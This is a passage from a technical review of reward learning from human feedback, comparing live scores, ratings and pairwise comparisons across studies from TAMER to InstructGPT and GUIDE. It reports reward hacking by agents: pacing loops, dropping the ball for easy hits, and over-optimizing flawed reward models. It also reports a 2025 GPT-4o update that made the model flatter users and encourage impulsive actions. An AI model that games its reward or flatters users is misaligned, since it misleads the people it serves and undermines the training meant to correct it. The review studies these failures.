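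With a reward model, the agent can also maximize reward over time. Christiano and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 in the games and 0.995 for the robots, compared with TAMER's 0. VI-TAMER did this without comparisons, maximizing the sum of rewards predicted from live scores. Both designs depend on whether it makes sense to add up what people report.

The comparison itself does, however, remove a constant positive bias, because a constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. Rising standards also cancel if they rise equally for both clips. An engineer could try to correct scores by subtracting each person's average, but that would also remove real improvement if the agent got better during training.

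Comparisons have drawbacks too. The judge has to watch two clips to give one answer, and the answer contains little information. Ibarz and colleagues put the rate at 750 answers per hour and called this an inefficient use of human time. An answer also doesn't show how much better one clip is. If a clip worth 10 points loses to another, the answer is the same whether the other is worth 11 or 100. The reward model can learn the size of the gap only from more comparisons involving clips of intermediate value, or from judges' mistakes, if judges make more of them when two clips are close in value.

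### The missing zero point

Comparisons don't determine where zero lies on the reward scale, so Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards to average zero. If a task ends when the agent reaches its goal, this can create a positive circuit, a loop of actions with net positive reward that the agent may repeat instead of reaching the goal.

For example, suppose that on the six-square floor the reward model gives 1 for a step closer to the charging station and 0 for any other move, and that one move in five in the recorded clips is a step closer. The average reward is then 0.2, and subtracting it leaves 0.8 for a step closer and -0.2 for any other move. With gamma at 0.99, a robot that steps forward and back forever gets a discounted total of about 30, while one that goes straight to the station in three steps gets about 2.4. The robot therefore keeps pacing and never charges its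 battery, even though no judge preferred pacing to reaching the station.

In a continuing task, the zero point doesn't affect a perfect planner. The direct route would bring 0.8 on every step and be worth 80, so the robot would choose it.

Christiano and colleagues made their tasks continuing by removing the endings. When a simulated robot fell over, the attempt continued and the programmed reward included a penalty instead. Atari agents received no signal when they lost a life or a game, so they experienced one continuous game. (A list of standard settings in the same appendix conflicts with this, because it includes the loss of a life as an ending.) The researchers removed endings because they can reveal something about the task, and they wanted human answers to be the agent's only guidance. They did not mention the zero point, but the change gave their far-sighted agents the kind of task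 in which Knox and Stone's had done best. The 2017 results therefore don't show that an average of zero is safe when tasks end.

Later work treated the sign of learned rewards as a practical problem. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) describes a method that learns from comparisons and forces all rewards to have the same sign. For a landing task, its designers made every reward negative because the task usually ended in success and they didn't want the agent to delay. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for learned rewards, includes a task for detecting agents that always stop early or always carry on. The task has two versions, one giving +1 on every step and the other giving -1, so an agent with either habit does well in only one.

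The clearest experimental evidence comes from agents that learn their rewards from demonstrations. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents whose learned rewards were all positive never learned the task and always continued until time ran out. Negative rewards worked better when success was the only possible ending, but when there were several endings, they led agents to finish sooner and succeed less often. Knox and Stone had rejected subtracting a constant from human reward for the same reason.

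Removing the endings also has a drawback. In the submarine game Seaquest, the player has to surface for air. Ibarz and colleagues also removed endings, and their agents never learned to surface. The penalty for losing a game was small, and an agent that stayed underwater had more time to shoot enemies. The comparisons also didn't capture how many more points the agent could earn by bringing divers to the surface. The agents scored about 500, while the same algorithm with the true reward scored 12,400, although it also received far more feedback.

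### What people report when they compare

The contractors' instructions were to choose the clip "in which better things happen", judge only events they could see, and ignore how the agent had got into its situation. This is close to asking for a reward in the technical sense, whereas a TAMER trainer is supposed to consider where an action will lead.

Ibarz and colleagues gave their contractors similar instructions, but the contractors didn't always follow them and tried to steer the agents instead. They preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction, and this produced what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent repeated useless behavior. In Montezuma's Revenge they punished deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes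 gain reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. Beam Rider was the only game tested with human answers in which the agent did better with people than with the simulated judge.

Human error explains part of the difference, since Ibarz and colleagues estimated that 5% to 10% of the answers were wrong. But the behavior in Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge closely resembles that of agents that maximized live human reward. Comparisons don't remove people's preference for steps that look like progress, and an agent can repeat those steps without making any progress.

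Knox, who had designed TAMER with Stone, later examined the assumption that people compare clips by adding up rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps toward the goal, and the other shows two steps away from it. Both total -2, so the usual formula predicts that people will choose each clip half the time, although almost anyone would prefer the first.

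Their alternative is *regret*, which measures how much return the agent gives up by not taking the best actions. Steps toward the goal have a regret of 0. Each step away has a regret of 2, one for the step itself and one for the step back, so the second clip has a regret of 4. With negative regret in place of total reward, the formula predicts that people will choose the first clip about 98% of the time. Knox and colleagues collected people's comparisons in a grid world and found that regret predicted them better than total reward did. Reward functions learned with the regret model also tended to produce better policies. The model assumes that people can recognize the best action, which becomes less plausible as tasks get harder.

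The negative of an action's regret is its advantage relative to the best policy, whereas COACH uses the advantage relative to the agent's current policy. If people compare clips by regret, a reward model trained in the usual way learns the advantage relative to the best policy, and the agent then treats it as a reward. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) showed that when the learned values are exact, the best action in every state has a value of 0 and all others are negative. No loop can then have a positive total, and an agent that maximizes the sum still behaves correctly.

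Learned values are not exact, though. When the best action in some state isn't worth exactly 0, the damage depends on how much reward a loop can collect, as it did with live scores. Rescaling to an average of zero makes this worse in tasks that end, because it raises values that should be zero or below. Knox and colleagues recommend skipping the sum and taking the action with the highest predicted value, which is the rule TAMER used in 2008. Their analysis helps explain why reward models trained on comparisons work well in practice, but it weakens the claim that comparisons reveal a reward that an agent should maximize over time.

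### One reward for a whole answer

Researchers who applied the method to language models avoided the zero-point problem because of how they set up the task. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a model to summarize Reddit posts. People chose the better of two summaries, and the researchers trained a reward model on 64,832 such comparisons. The reward model gave one reward for each complete summary, and the discount factor was 1. Adding 5 to every reward therefore adds 5 to the total for every summary, whatever its length, and doesn't change how the summaries rank. The language model also can't collect the reward twice by repeating its actions. The researchers still had to choose a zero point, and they set the average reward for the human-written reference summaries to 0.

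People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitating human summaries. But the reward model had the same weakness as in the Atari games. When the researchers optimized too strongly against an early version, its predictions eventually ran opposite to people's preferences. They limited this by penalizing the language model for moving too far from its starting point.

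They justified using comparisons instead of scores in one sentence of a footnote, which pointed to recent work such as *ACUTE-EVAL*, a 2019 paper by Li, Weston and Roller on evaluating dialogue systems. Pairs of researchers agreed on 73% of comparisons, when guessing would give about 50%. This shows that people are fairly consistent when they compare summaries, but not that scores would have been less consistent. The researchers also trusted scores enough to rate finished summaries from 1 to 7.

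In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the same method to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to follow instructions, and called the result InstructGPT. To collect comparisons faster, they asked people to rank four to nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking nine answers gives 36 comparisons, or four for each answer read, whereas judging separate pairs requires reading two answers for each comparison. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. That is strong evidence for training on human judgments, but the experiment can't show that comparisons were the reason, because it didn't include a version that learned from scores.

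InstructGPT received its reward after one answer, and the episode then ended. Knox and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that using this method for a conversation with several turns amounts to setting the discount factor to 0, because it treats each answer as a single action and doesn't account for the effect on later turns. TAMER is myopic in the same way, since it chooses each action only for its immediate reward. Maximizing a learned reward over time, which mattered so much for robots and games, therefore played little part in this use of the method.

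Precedent also helped comparisons spread, since later teams could reuse a method that had already worked. Ranking several answers at once is also convenient. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025), a paper on teaching robots with hints such as "more to the left", states that trainers find comparisons easier than absolute judgments, but supports this with a citation instead of new data. Precedent and convenience are sensible reasons to choose comparisons, but they don't show that people judge better by comparing.

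### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down in ChatGPT

By 2025, OpenAI was combining several kinds of reward. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes rating a language model's answers, using a variety of sources, on criteria such as whether they are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written specification, and whether users like them. Some of these ratings don't require a second answer for comparison. For example, if a problem has a known solution, a program can check a single answer against it.

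The same account explains what went wrong with an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but believes they can favor agreeable answers. It also believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

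A thumbs-up is evaluative feedback, like a press of TAMER's reward key, but it comes from a customer who wants help rather than a trainer with a behavior in mind. The episode doesn't show how much of the problem the ratings caused, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It also isn't evidence that comparisons would have been safer. If people like flattery, they may choose the flattering answer from a pair as readily as they give it a thumbs-up. Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on a small number of users, using measures that included both side-by-side comparisons and thumbs ratings, and these users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions.

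## Experiments that collect both scores and comparisons

Researchers who train agents on comparisons often say that people find comparing two things easier than scoring one, and do it more consistently. Several experiments test this by collecting both kinds of judgment. In most of them, people judged recordings or finished texts without time pressure, and their answers didn't change what they saw next. The findings on how people use a scale, and how often they contradict themselves, probably apply to live trainers too. We can learn little from them about reaction time, or about standards that rise as an agent improves.

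### Guessing ages, areas and distances

Some of the best evidence for comparisons comes from tasks unrelated to training agents. For *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven experiments on Mechanical Turk with 100 people each. They randomly assigned each person either to give a number for each item or to see the same items in pairs and pick the one with the larger number. To measure both groups in the same way, they turned the numbers into comparisons. For example, guessing that one person is 40 and the next is 35 counted as judging the first to be older.

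| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
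| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their error figures measure how often people disagreed with each other. Comparing did better than scoring in all seven tasks. The researchers conclude that people don't compare two items by first scoring each one in their heads.

The times make comparing look faster than it was, because each comparison covered two items and people who compared therefore seem to have given about half as many answers. Per answer, comparing was clearly faster than scoring only for distances and spelling mistakes.

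Comparisons can produce fewer errors per answer and still give a worse final estimate, because a score can contain more information than a choice between two items. Shah, Parekh and colleagues showed mathematically that comparisons give better estimates only if their error rate is low enough. They recommend trying both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing one.

### Translations scored and compared

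The main counterexample to the usual claim comes from machine translation. A team had earlier tried and failed to improve an online shop's translations using 148,000 user ratings on a five-star scale, and suspected that the ratings were unreliable. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) therefore studied which kind of feedback people give most reliably, and whether reliable feedback leads to a better system.

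One experiment used 400 pairs of machine translations from German TED talks, chosen to be similar in length but different in quality. Sixteen university students scored the 800 translations one at a time, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Fourteen students saw the translations in pairs and chose the better one or "no preference". The researchers repeated a quarter of the material to check whether each student gave the same answer again.

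Some students scored more generously than others, and some used more of the scale. To correct for this, the researchers *standardized* the scores by subtracting each student's average and dividing by that student's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores were. Suppose a generous student averages 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a strict one averages 2.5 with a standard deviation of 1. A 4.5 from the first and a 3.5 from the second both become +1.

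The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Judgments | Between students | Same student, second time |
|---|---|---|
| Scores as given | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Standardized scores | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Comparisons | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Standardized scores, 8 most consistent students | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Comparisons, 5 most consistent students | 0.39 | 0.73 |

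Before standardizing, the two methods produced almost the same agreement between students. Standardizing significantly improved agreement on the scores, making it slightly higher than agreement on comparisons, but the difference between the two methods was not significant. Students who compared translations agreed with themselves more often, but with so few people this difference could be chance (p = 0.16). When the researchers removed the most disputed translations instead of the least consistent students, agreement was slightly higher for comparisons (0.35) than for scores (0.32).

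The students found comparing slightly easier than scoring, rating it 5.7 on average against 4.8, on a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy). Those who scored had trouble weighing different kinds of errors against each other, and those who compared had trouble when the two translations were similar or equally bad.

Kreutzer and colleagues then trained one reward model on the standardized scores and another on the comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry formula. On new translations, the first model's predictions correlated more strongly with the number of edits needed to reach a human translation (0.22, against 0.13 for the second). They used each reward model to train the translation system and measured the result in BLEU, which rates a text from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human translation. The system's score rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with the model trained on scores, and to 27.8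 with the one trained on comparisons.

Scores therefore trained the better system, but probably not because the students scored more reliably than they compared. In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the students' judgments with labels calculated from human translations. The systems reached 28.2 with scores and 27.8 with comparisons, so the gap was about as large without the students' errors. The students' judgments were also too few, so the reward models learned mostly from 90,000 additional translations with calculated labels. Part of the gap may come from how well each training formula used these extra translations. Using only the most consistent students' scores did not significantly improve the system.

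The study shows that people can score as reliably as they compare, after correction for their scoring habits. That correction suits a fixed set of translations better than live training, where it could also remove real improvement from the scores.

### Scoring a robot's actions from 0 to 10

Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, studied feedback closer to what TAMER and COACH receive. They asked whether people should label single actions "good" or "bad", or score them from 0 to 10, but did not collect comparisons. Ninety Mechanical Turk workers, 45 per method, watched three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. After 100 clips, the workers saw the same 100 again without warning.

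People who chose between "good" and "bad" gave the same answer the second time for 76.3% of clips. Those who gave numerical scores repeated the exact score for only 25.2%, but came within one point for 58.2% and within two points for 77.7%. Random scores would agree within two points only about 40% of the time, while random choices between "good" and "bad" would agree 50% of the time. Scoring took no longer than the binary choice. The two kinds of feedback correlated about equally with the quantities that TAMER, COACH and policy shaping are designed to learn from it.

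Scores were more sensitive to changes in people's standards. Between the first and second viewing, 27 of the 45 people who scored changed their pattern of feedback significantly, compared with 15 of the 45 who used "good" and "bad". More people became generous than strict. The robot behaved identically both times, so improvement can't explain the change. The same drift could affect live training.

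A scale from 0 to 10 also has no obvious point where praise turns into punishment. TAMER's predictions start at 0, so if all scores are positive, a bad action that once earned a 2 looks better than one the agent has never tried. Subtracting 5 from every score doesn't help if the trainer gives bad actions a 6 and good ones a 9, because the bad actions still score above 0.

Yu and colleagues' correction, called STEADY, estimates the line between each person's positive and negative scores. It splits the first 20 scores at their average into a positive and a negative group. It then adds each new score to whichever group keeps the two further apart, and occasionally moves borderline scores between them. The agent receives the group's sign multiplied by a weight, which is larger for scores further from the other group, so a 10 counts for more than an 8 even if both are praise.

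The researchers trained a separate TAMER agent on each person's recorded feedback and ran it ten times on the real robot. The best possible result was 14 points. With STEADY, agents that learned from scores averaged 4.2 points more than agents that learned from "good" and "bad", and 5.1 more than agents that learned from scores with 5 subtracted. Without STEADY, then, scores had no advantage over "good" and "bad". Another correction, which treated a score as positive if it was above the average of the last 20, did worst. This may be because it labels some actions as bad even during a run of good ones, a risk of standardizing during live training. The researchers didn't test STEADY's signs without its weights, so it's unclear which produced the gain.

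### Rating one clip or choosing between two

In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) made the comparison that the 2017 experiments had left out, by having people give both kinds of feedback on clips of simulated robots. Their reward model predicts a total reward for each clip and sets the boundaries between ratings so that each rating covers as many clips as the person assigned to it. If someone called 30 of 100 clips "bad", the boundary falls between the 30th and 31st lowest predicted totals. Strict and generous raters can therefore have different boundaries.

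Twenty non-experts each spent 30 minutes rating clips as "good" or "bad" and 30 minutes choosing the better of two clips, in random order. They averaged 14.0 ratings per minute and 8.7 comparisons per minute. Because each comparison involved two clips, they watched more clips per minute when comparing.

In the two tasks that had a programmed reward to check against, each with seven people, agents trained on ratings did about as well as agents trained on comparisons, or better. Six people taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip. White and colleagues thought the best flip learned from ratings looked better than the best one learned from comparisons, but they judged this themselves. In a questionnaire, participants liked the two methods equally but found comparing more demanding and more discouraging. Kreutzer's students reported the opposite. Deciding whether one short clip is good may be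 easier than giving a long translation a score out of five.

The study was small, and people chose between only two ratings. To test longer scales, one of the researchers rated clips on scales of two to eight options, and scales with three to seven worked better than those with two or eight. In simulations, where a program supplied all the labels, ratings beat comparisons in both tasks, but adding options helped in one task and hurt in the other. White and colleagues expected ratings to work best early in training and comparisons later, because ratings can't distinguish between two clips that are both "good". Researchers have continued to develop the approach, for example in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026).

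Other designs combine scores and comparisons. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), people used a slider to show how strongly they preferred one robot trajectory to another. They found it slightly easier to just pick one, but the robot learned significantly better from the slider. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) describes a scoring screen that shows four earlier clips with their scores to help people score consistently. Only a handful of people tried it.

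### When bias favors comparisons

In *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) worked out mathematically which assumptions make comparisons better than scores. They studied the simplest case, in which an agent makes one choice, receives one reward and stops. The agent learns from a fixed record of human judgments.

They assume that ratings are biased but on average put the options in the right order. In their example, the true reward r lies between 0 and 1, and the average rating is r². Two poor options with true rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 then get average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04. The order is right, but the gap has shrunk from 0.1 to 0.03, so it takes more ratings to tell the options apart. In the worst case, halving the agent's expected loss takes 16 times as many ratings.

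Random variation in ratings can be more harmful than bias. If some ratings are far off and the record contains few examples of some options, a few ratings that are too high by chance can make a bad option look like the best. Ji and colleagues proved that a standard cautious algorithm, which marks down options that rarely appear in the record, can keep choosing the wrong one no matter how large the record grows. It would avoid this if it were given the exact distribution of the errors, but nobody knows that distribution for real people.

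For comparisons, they first assume that people follow the Bradley-Terry formula with the true rewards, so there is no bias. Halving the expected loss then takes only four times as many judgments. Comparisons do better under these assumptions, but mainly because the model includes bias only in ratings.

Ji and colleagues then put the same bias into the comparisons, so that people compare r² instead of r. For a choice between two options, they proved that

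ratings needed / comparisons needed < 0.25 × σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the random error in ratings. If σ² is 1, ratings need less than a quarter as many judgments. Ratings are sure to need fewer whenever σ² is 4 or less. A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2, twice the width of the whole scale, so comparisons have no proven advantage at any realistic level of error.

This result depends on how error-prone the comparisons are. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, when options are scored from 0 to 1, people prefer the best possible option to the worst only 73% of the time. People who rarely make such obvious mistakes would need fewer comparisons than the theorem assumes.

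Ji and colleagues argue that people's comparisons probably contain less bias and error than their scores, because comparisons have worked so well in practice. That is plausible, but InstructGPT's success is weak evidence for it without a matching version trained on scores. Standardizing scores wouldn't remove the bias in their example, because it corrects a person's average and spread but not a curve like r².

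*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar question in ten simulated environments, mostly robot or driving tasks. A program, rather than people, produced all the labels. It used the clips' true rewards to rate each one from 1 to 10 and to choose the better of two. It left out pairs that were nearly equal, so the comparisons excluded the hardest cases. The study also tested four other kinds of feedback: demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of how good certain kinds of situation are, and comparisons between such descriptions.

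Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments, and the two based on descriptions generally did best. When Metz and colleagues added errors to the feedback, the reward models trained on ratings and on comparisons both lost more accuracy than those trained on descriptions. They see these results as a challenge to the assumption that comparisons are best. But their simulated judge never got tired, changed its standards or used the rating scale differently from another judge. The results therefore show how useful each kind of feedback would be if people were equally good at giving all of them.

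Metz and colleagues call for studies with real people. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues write in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* that researchers often use simulated feedback because user studies are expensive and complicated. *MAVRL* (2026) continues the work on combining feedback by learning one reward function from several types at once.

### Judging the answers of language models

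People can judge the same answers differently when they rate them than when they compare them. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings from 1 to 7 and separate comparisons for answers from a small language model. The ratings and comparisons did not match for 58% of 500 pairs. This count is strict, because it includes pairs that received equal ratings but a clear preference in the comparison. Part of the mismatch is also ordinary disagreement between people, since a fourth person's comparison matched the majority of three others only 63% of the time. But people also seemed to favor more detailed answers when rating and more accurate ones when comparing.

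Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both from GPT-3.5 instead of people, and used each model to pick the best of several answers. When people evaluated the results by comparing answers, the comparison model's picks improved on the original system by 11.2 percentage points and the rating model's by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the improvements were 4 points for the comparison model and 5 for the rating model. Each model did better than the other when people evaluated answers with the kind of feedback it was trained on. Researchers often evaluate chatbots trained on comparisons by asking people to compare answers, which may make this kind of training look better than it is.

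A direct test in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (May 2026) favors comparisons. People made aesthetic judgments by both methods, and each person's ranking of the items correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. People used the rating scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and one person gave the highest or lowest score 81% of the time while another did so 10% of the time. Standardizing each person's ratings wouldn't close the gap in agreement, because it doesn't change the order in which that person ranks the items.

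Comparisons can be unstable too. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of language-model answers and then repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers tested their models only on the "much better" comparisons. They did not run the same test on scores.

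Better instructions may matter as much as the choice of method. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test for reward models that judge answers about images, asked three experts whether each answer was correct and which of two answers was better. After the instructions were revised to focus on major errors and omissions, unanimous agreement on correctness rose from 61% to 75%. Agreement on the comparisons, measured slightly differently, rose from 63% to 75%.

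Many developers now use language models as judges, and the case for comparisons may be weaker for these judges. In *AIR* (2025), training worked better when a language model scored each answer separately than when it compared answers in pairs. This result is weak evidence about people, who get tired and change their standards in ways that a program with fixed settings does not.

Even perfectly reliable comparisons don't record how much better one answer is than another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) proved in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that this can make it impossible to identify the model people would like best. Suppose one model corrects a serious factual error in its answer to one question, and another slightly improves the style of its answer to a different question. Each model wins one comparison, so a developer choosing between them has to know which improvement matters more. The comparisons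 usually lack this information because people rarely compare answers to different questions. Whitfill and Slocum collected 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay for a better answer. Models trained on these judgments as well as comparisons did better on standard tests than models trained only on comparisons.

Developers can also use scores and comparisons together. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) added human comparisons to a set of answers that people had already rated, and trained a reward model on both. On October 1, 2024, the model ranked first among more than 140 on RewardBench, a standard test of how well reward models pick the better answer.

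## Deep TAMER, GUIDE and Pref-GUIDE: live feedback with deep networks

Some researchers kept working on live scoring after Christiano and colleagues published their comparison method in 2017. Their first problem was getting agents to learn from images. TAMER and COACH had relied on features chosen by a programmer, such as the number of holes in a Tetris board. A deep network can find its own features, but it normally needs far more data than one person can supply in a sitting. Later researchers also used deep networks to keep training the agent after the person had left. This led to Pref-GUIDE, which turns live scores into comparisons, so both kinds of data come from the same people's feedback.

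### Deep TAMER learns Bowling from the screen

In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) had people teach an agent the Atari game Bowling. The agent received the two latest game images, or 51,200 numbers. About 20 times a second, it chose to move up, move down, bowl or do nothing. The highest possible score is 270, and several deep reinforcement learning programs had reached only 35 to 70 after days of training.

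Deep TAMER chooses actions the same way TAMER does. To make this practical with images, the researchers first trained an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder learned from screens recorded during random play, so it needed no human feedback. Its compressing half reduced the 51,200 numbers to 100 and then stayed fixed. The trainer's feedback only had to train a small network that took those 100 numbers as input.

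Deep TAMER also reused feedback. TAMER learned once from each press, but Deep TAMER stored every press along with the actions it might refer to. It learned from each new press immediately, and every 10 steps it also learned from a random sample of the stored ones. People pressed a key only about once every 25 steps, so it learned mostly from stored presses.

The last change was to how the program learns from feedback that it credits to several actions. Suppose the trainer presses "good" and the program gives half the credit to each of two recent actions. TAMER fits the weighted sum of its two predictions to the press, so predictions of 2 and 0 fit a press of +1 as well as 1 and 1 do. Deep TAMER moves each prediction separately toward +1. Warnell and colleagues thought this was closer to what trainers mean, since trainers judge individual actions.

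Nine people each played two games of Bowling, practiced training for 10 minutes, and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes, giving around 1,000 signals. On average, the agents passed their trainers' scores after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's score after 15. All nine agents at least matched their trainers, and six beat them. Another nine people used the original TAMER with the same images, and their agents learned nothing useful. Two standard deep reinforcement learning programs also failed to learn the game in 15 minutes.

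Trainers in Bowling tended to wait until the pins fell, 2 to 4 seconds after the actions that mattered. Deep TAMER therefore spread credit evenly over every step between 0.2 and 4 seconds before a press. At 20 steps per second, that covers about 76 steps, many of which had no effect on the throw. This worked better than a distribution that favored shorter delays, but how well it works depends on the game. In Bowling, the only game tested, each throw soon has a visible result that the trainer can judge it by.

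Deep TAMER showed that a person can teach an agent a task from images in minutes by giving live scores, whereas the comparison method of 2017 needed around 10 million steps of simulated play. However, Deep TAMER handles changes in the trainer's standards no better than TAMER does. It keeps every button press and samples them at random, so praise from the first minute is as likely to be drawn as criticism from the last.

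### Deep COACH in Minecraft

In 2019, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* applied COACH to images from Minecraft. One task was to find a gold block in the middle of a room, and the other was to keep walking clockwise around the room's edge. The agent could move forward or turn either way. Two of the researchers did all the training, which took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 presses per agent. They slowed the game down to give themselves time to react.

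Deep COACH also compressed the images with an autoencoder and reused feedback. It stored each press with up to 10 of the steps leading to it, and weighted old steps to account for changes in the policy since then. For example, if the agent had turned left with probability 0.5 but would now do so with probability 0.25, the step counted half as much. This corrects for how often the agent takes an action but doesn't update the trainer's judgment, so praise for a step that was once an improvement may be wrong when Deep COACH reuses it.

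Another change kept the action probabilities close together, so that a few presses could change which action the agent took. Without this, the original COACH sometimes kept repeating one action no matter how often the trainer punished it.

Deep COACH learned both tasks. Deep TAMER also learned to find the block, but it needed many presses before its behavior changed. On the patrol task it often stopped along the way, sometimes turning back and forth on the spot. Both programs occasionally forgot what they had learned. Deep COACH usually recovered after a few updates, while in some trials Deep TAMER never did. There were only five runs of the first task and three of the second. The trainers knew the algorithm, so these results show what Deep COACH can do when experts train it.

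### GUIDE: a score at every step

With Deep TAMER and Deep COACH, training stopped when the trainer left. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) used the trainer's feedback for ten minutes, then replaced the trainer with a model of that feedback.

In GUIDE, the trainer holds a mouse pointer over a window, and the pointer's position gives a score between -1 and +1 at every decision. The program shifts all the scores back by a fixed delay rather than estimating which action each one refers to. The researchers chose the delay, 2 seconds in one task and 1 second in the others, by trying the system themselves.

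GUIDE adds this score to the task reward, and the agent maximizes the discounted sum with gamma at 0.99. This kind of objective led Knox and Stone's agents into positive circuits. GUIDE's tasks offer some protection, although Zhang and colleagues don't discuss it. In the two navigation tasks, the agent loses 1 point per step and gains 10 at the goal. Even if the trainer gives the highest score, 1, at every step, wandering earns 0 per step, so no loop can have a positive total. Each attempt also ends after at most 15 seconds. The third task is a version of Bowling in which each decision is a whole throw, and the game always ends after ten throws.

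While the person is scoring, a second network learns to predict the score from what the agent sees and does, by minimizing the squared error. One attempt in five is set aside to check that the network isn't just memorizing. When the person leaves, the network's predictions replace the live scores.

Fifty adults with no training in the tasks or the algorithm took part. Besides Bowling, they trained an agent to find a treasure in a maze it could only partly see, and another to catch a hider that ran away. On Bowling, GUIDE did only slightly better than the same reinforcement learning algorithm without a person. On the two harder tasks, its success rate was up to 30% higher, and it matched the algorithm without a person in half the time. Averaged over all 50 trainers, GUIDE beat a version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points.

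The comparison with Deep TAMER doesn't show which part of GUIDE helped. Unlike GUIDE, Deep TAMER learned without the task reward, considered only immediate feedback and used discrete feedback. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and the researchers did not test a version of GUIDE with discrete feedback.

Zhang and colleagues describe their study, which had 50 outside participants, as the largest of its kind. Knox and Stone had 107 trainers in one maze experiment, but 50 is still unusual for agents that learn from images. Many comparison-based methods also haven't been tested on outsiders. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* cites a review of such methods from 2012 to 2024, which found that fewer than half had been tried on people other than their designers.

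Before training, everyone took six short tests, including reaction time, predicting a moving ball's position, and mentally rotating shapes. People who scored higher tended to train better agents, and the two shape puzzles were the strongest predictors. People with faster reactions tended to get better results in the chasing task, where the fixed one-second delay would suit some people better than others. The paper gives the overall correlation as 7.522 with a p-value of 0.001, but a correlation can't exceed 1, so the strength of the link is unknown. The link also doesn't show that these abilities cause better training, because people who tried harder on the tests may also have paid more attention to the agent.

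### Pref-GUIDE: turning scores into comparisons

In 2025, Ji and Chen, two of GUIDE's designers, returned to its recordings. They suspected that trainers had become stricter as their agents improved. A model learning to predict raw scores would then be trained on a high score for some behavior early on and a low score for the same behavior later. Their method, Pref-GUIDE, leaves the live phase unchanged and changes only how the model that replaces the trainer learns. That model learns from comparisons, which the program calculates from scores that people had given one at a time.

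Each recorded sample consists of three consecutive images, the agent's actions and a score. The program takes a window of 10 samples, or 5 seconds, and compares the scores of all 45 pairs in it. The sample with the higher score counts as better, but if the scores differ by less than 5% of the full range (0.1 on a scale from -1 to +1), the pair counts as a tie. The window then moves forward by one sample.

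For example, take a window of just three samples, with scores of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.25:

| Pair | Difference | Result |
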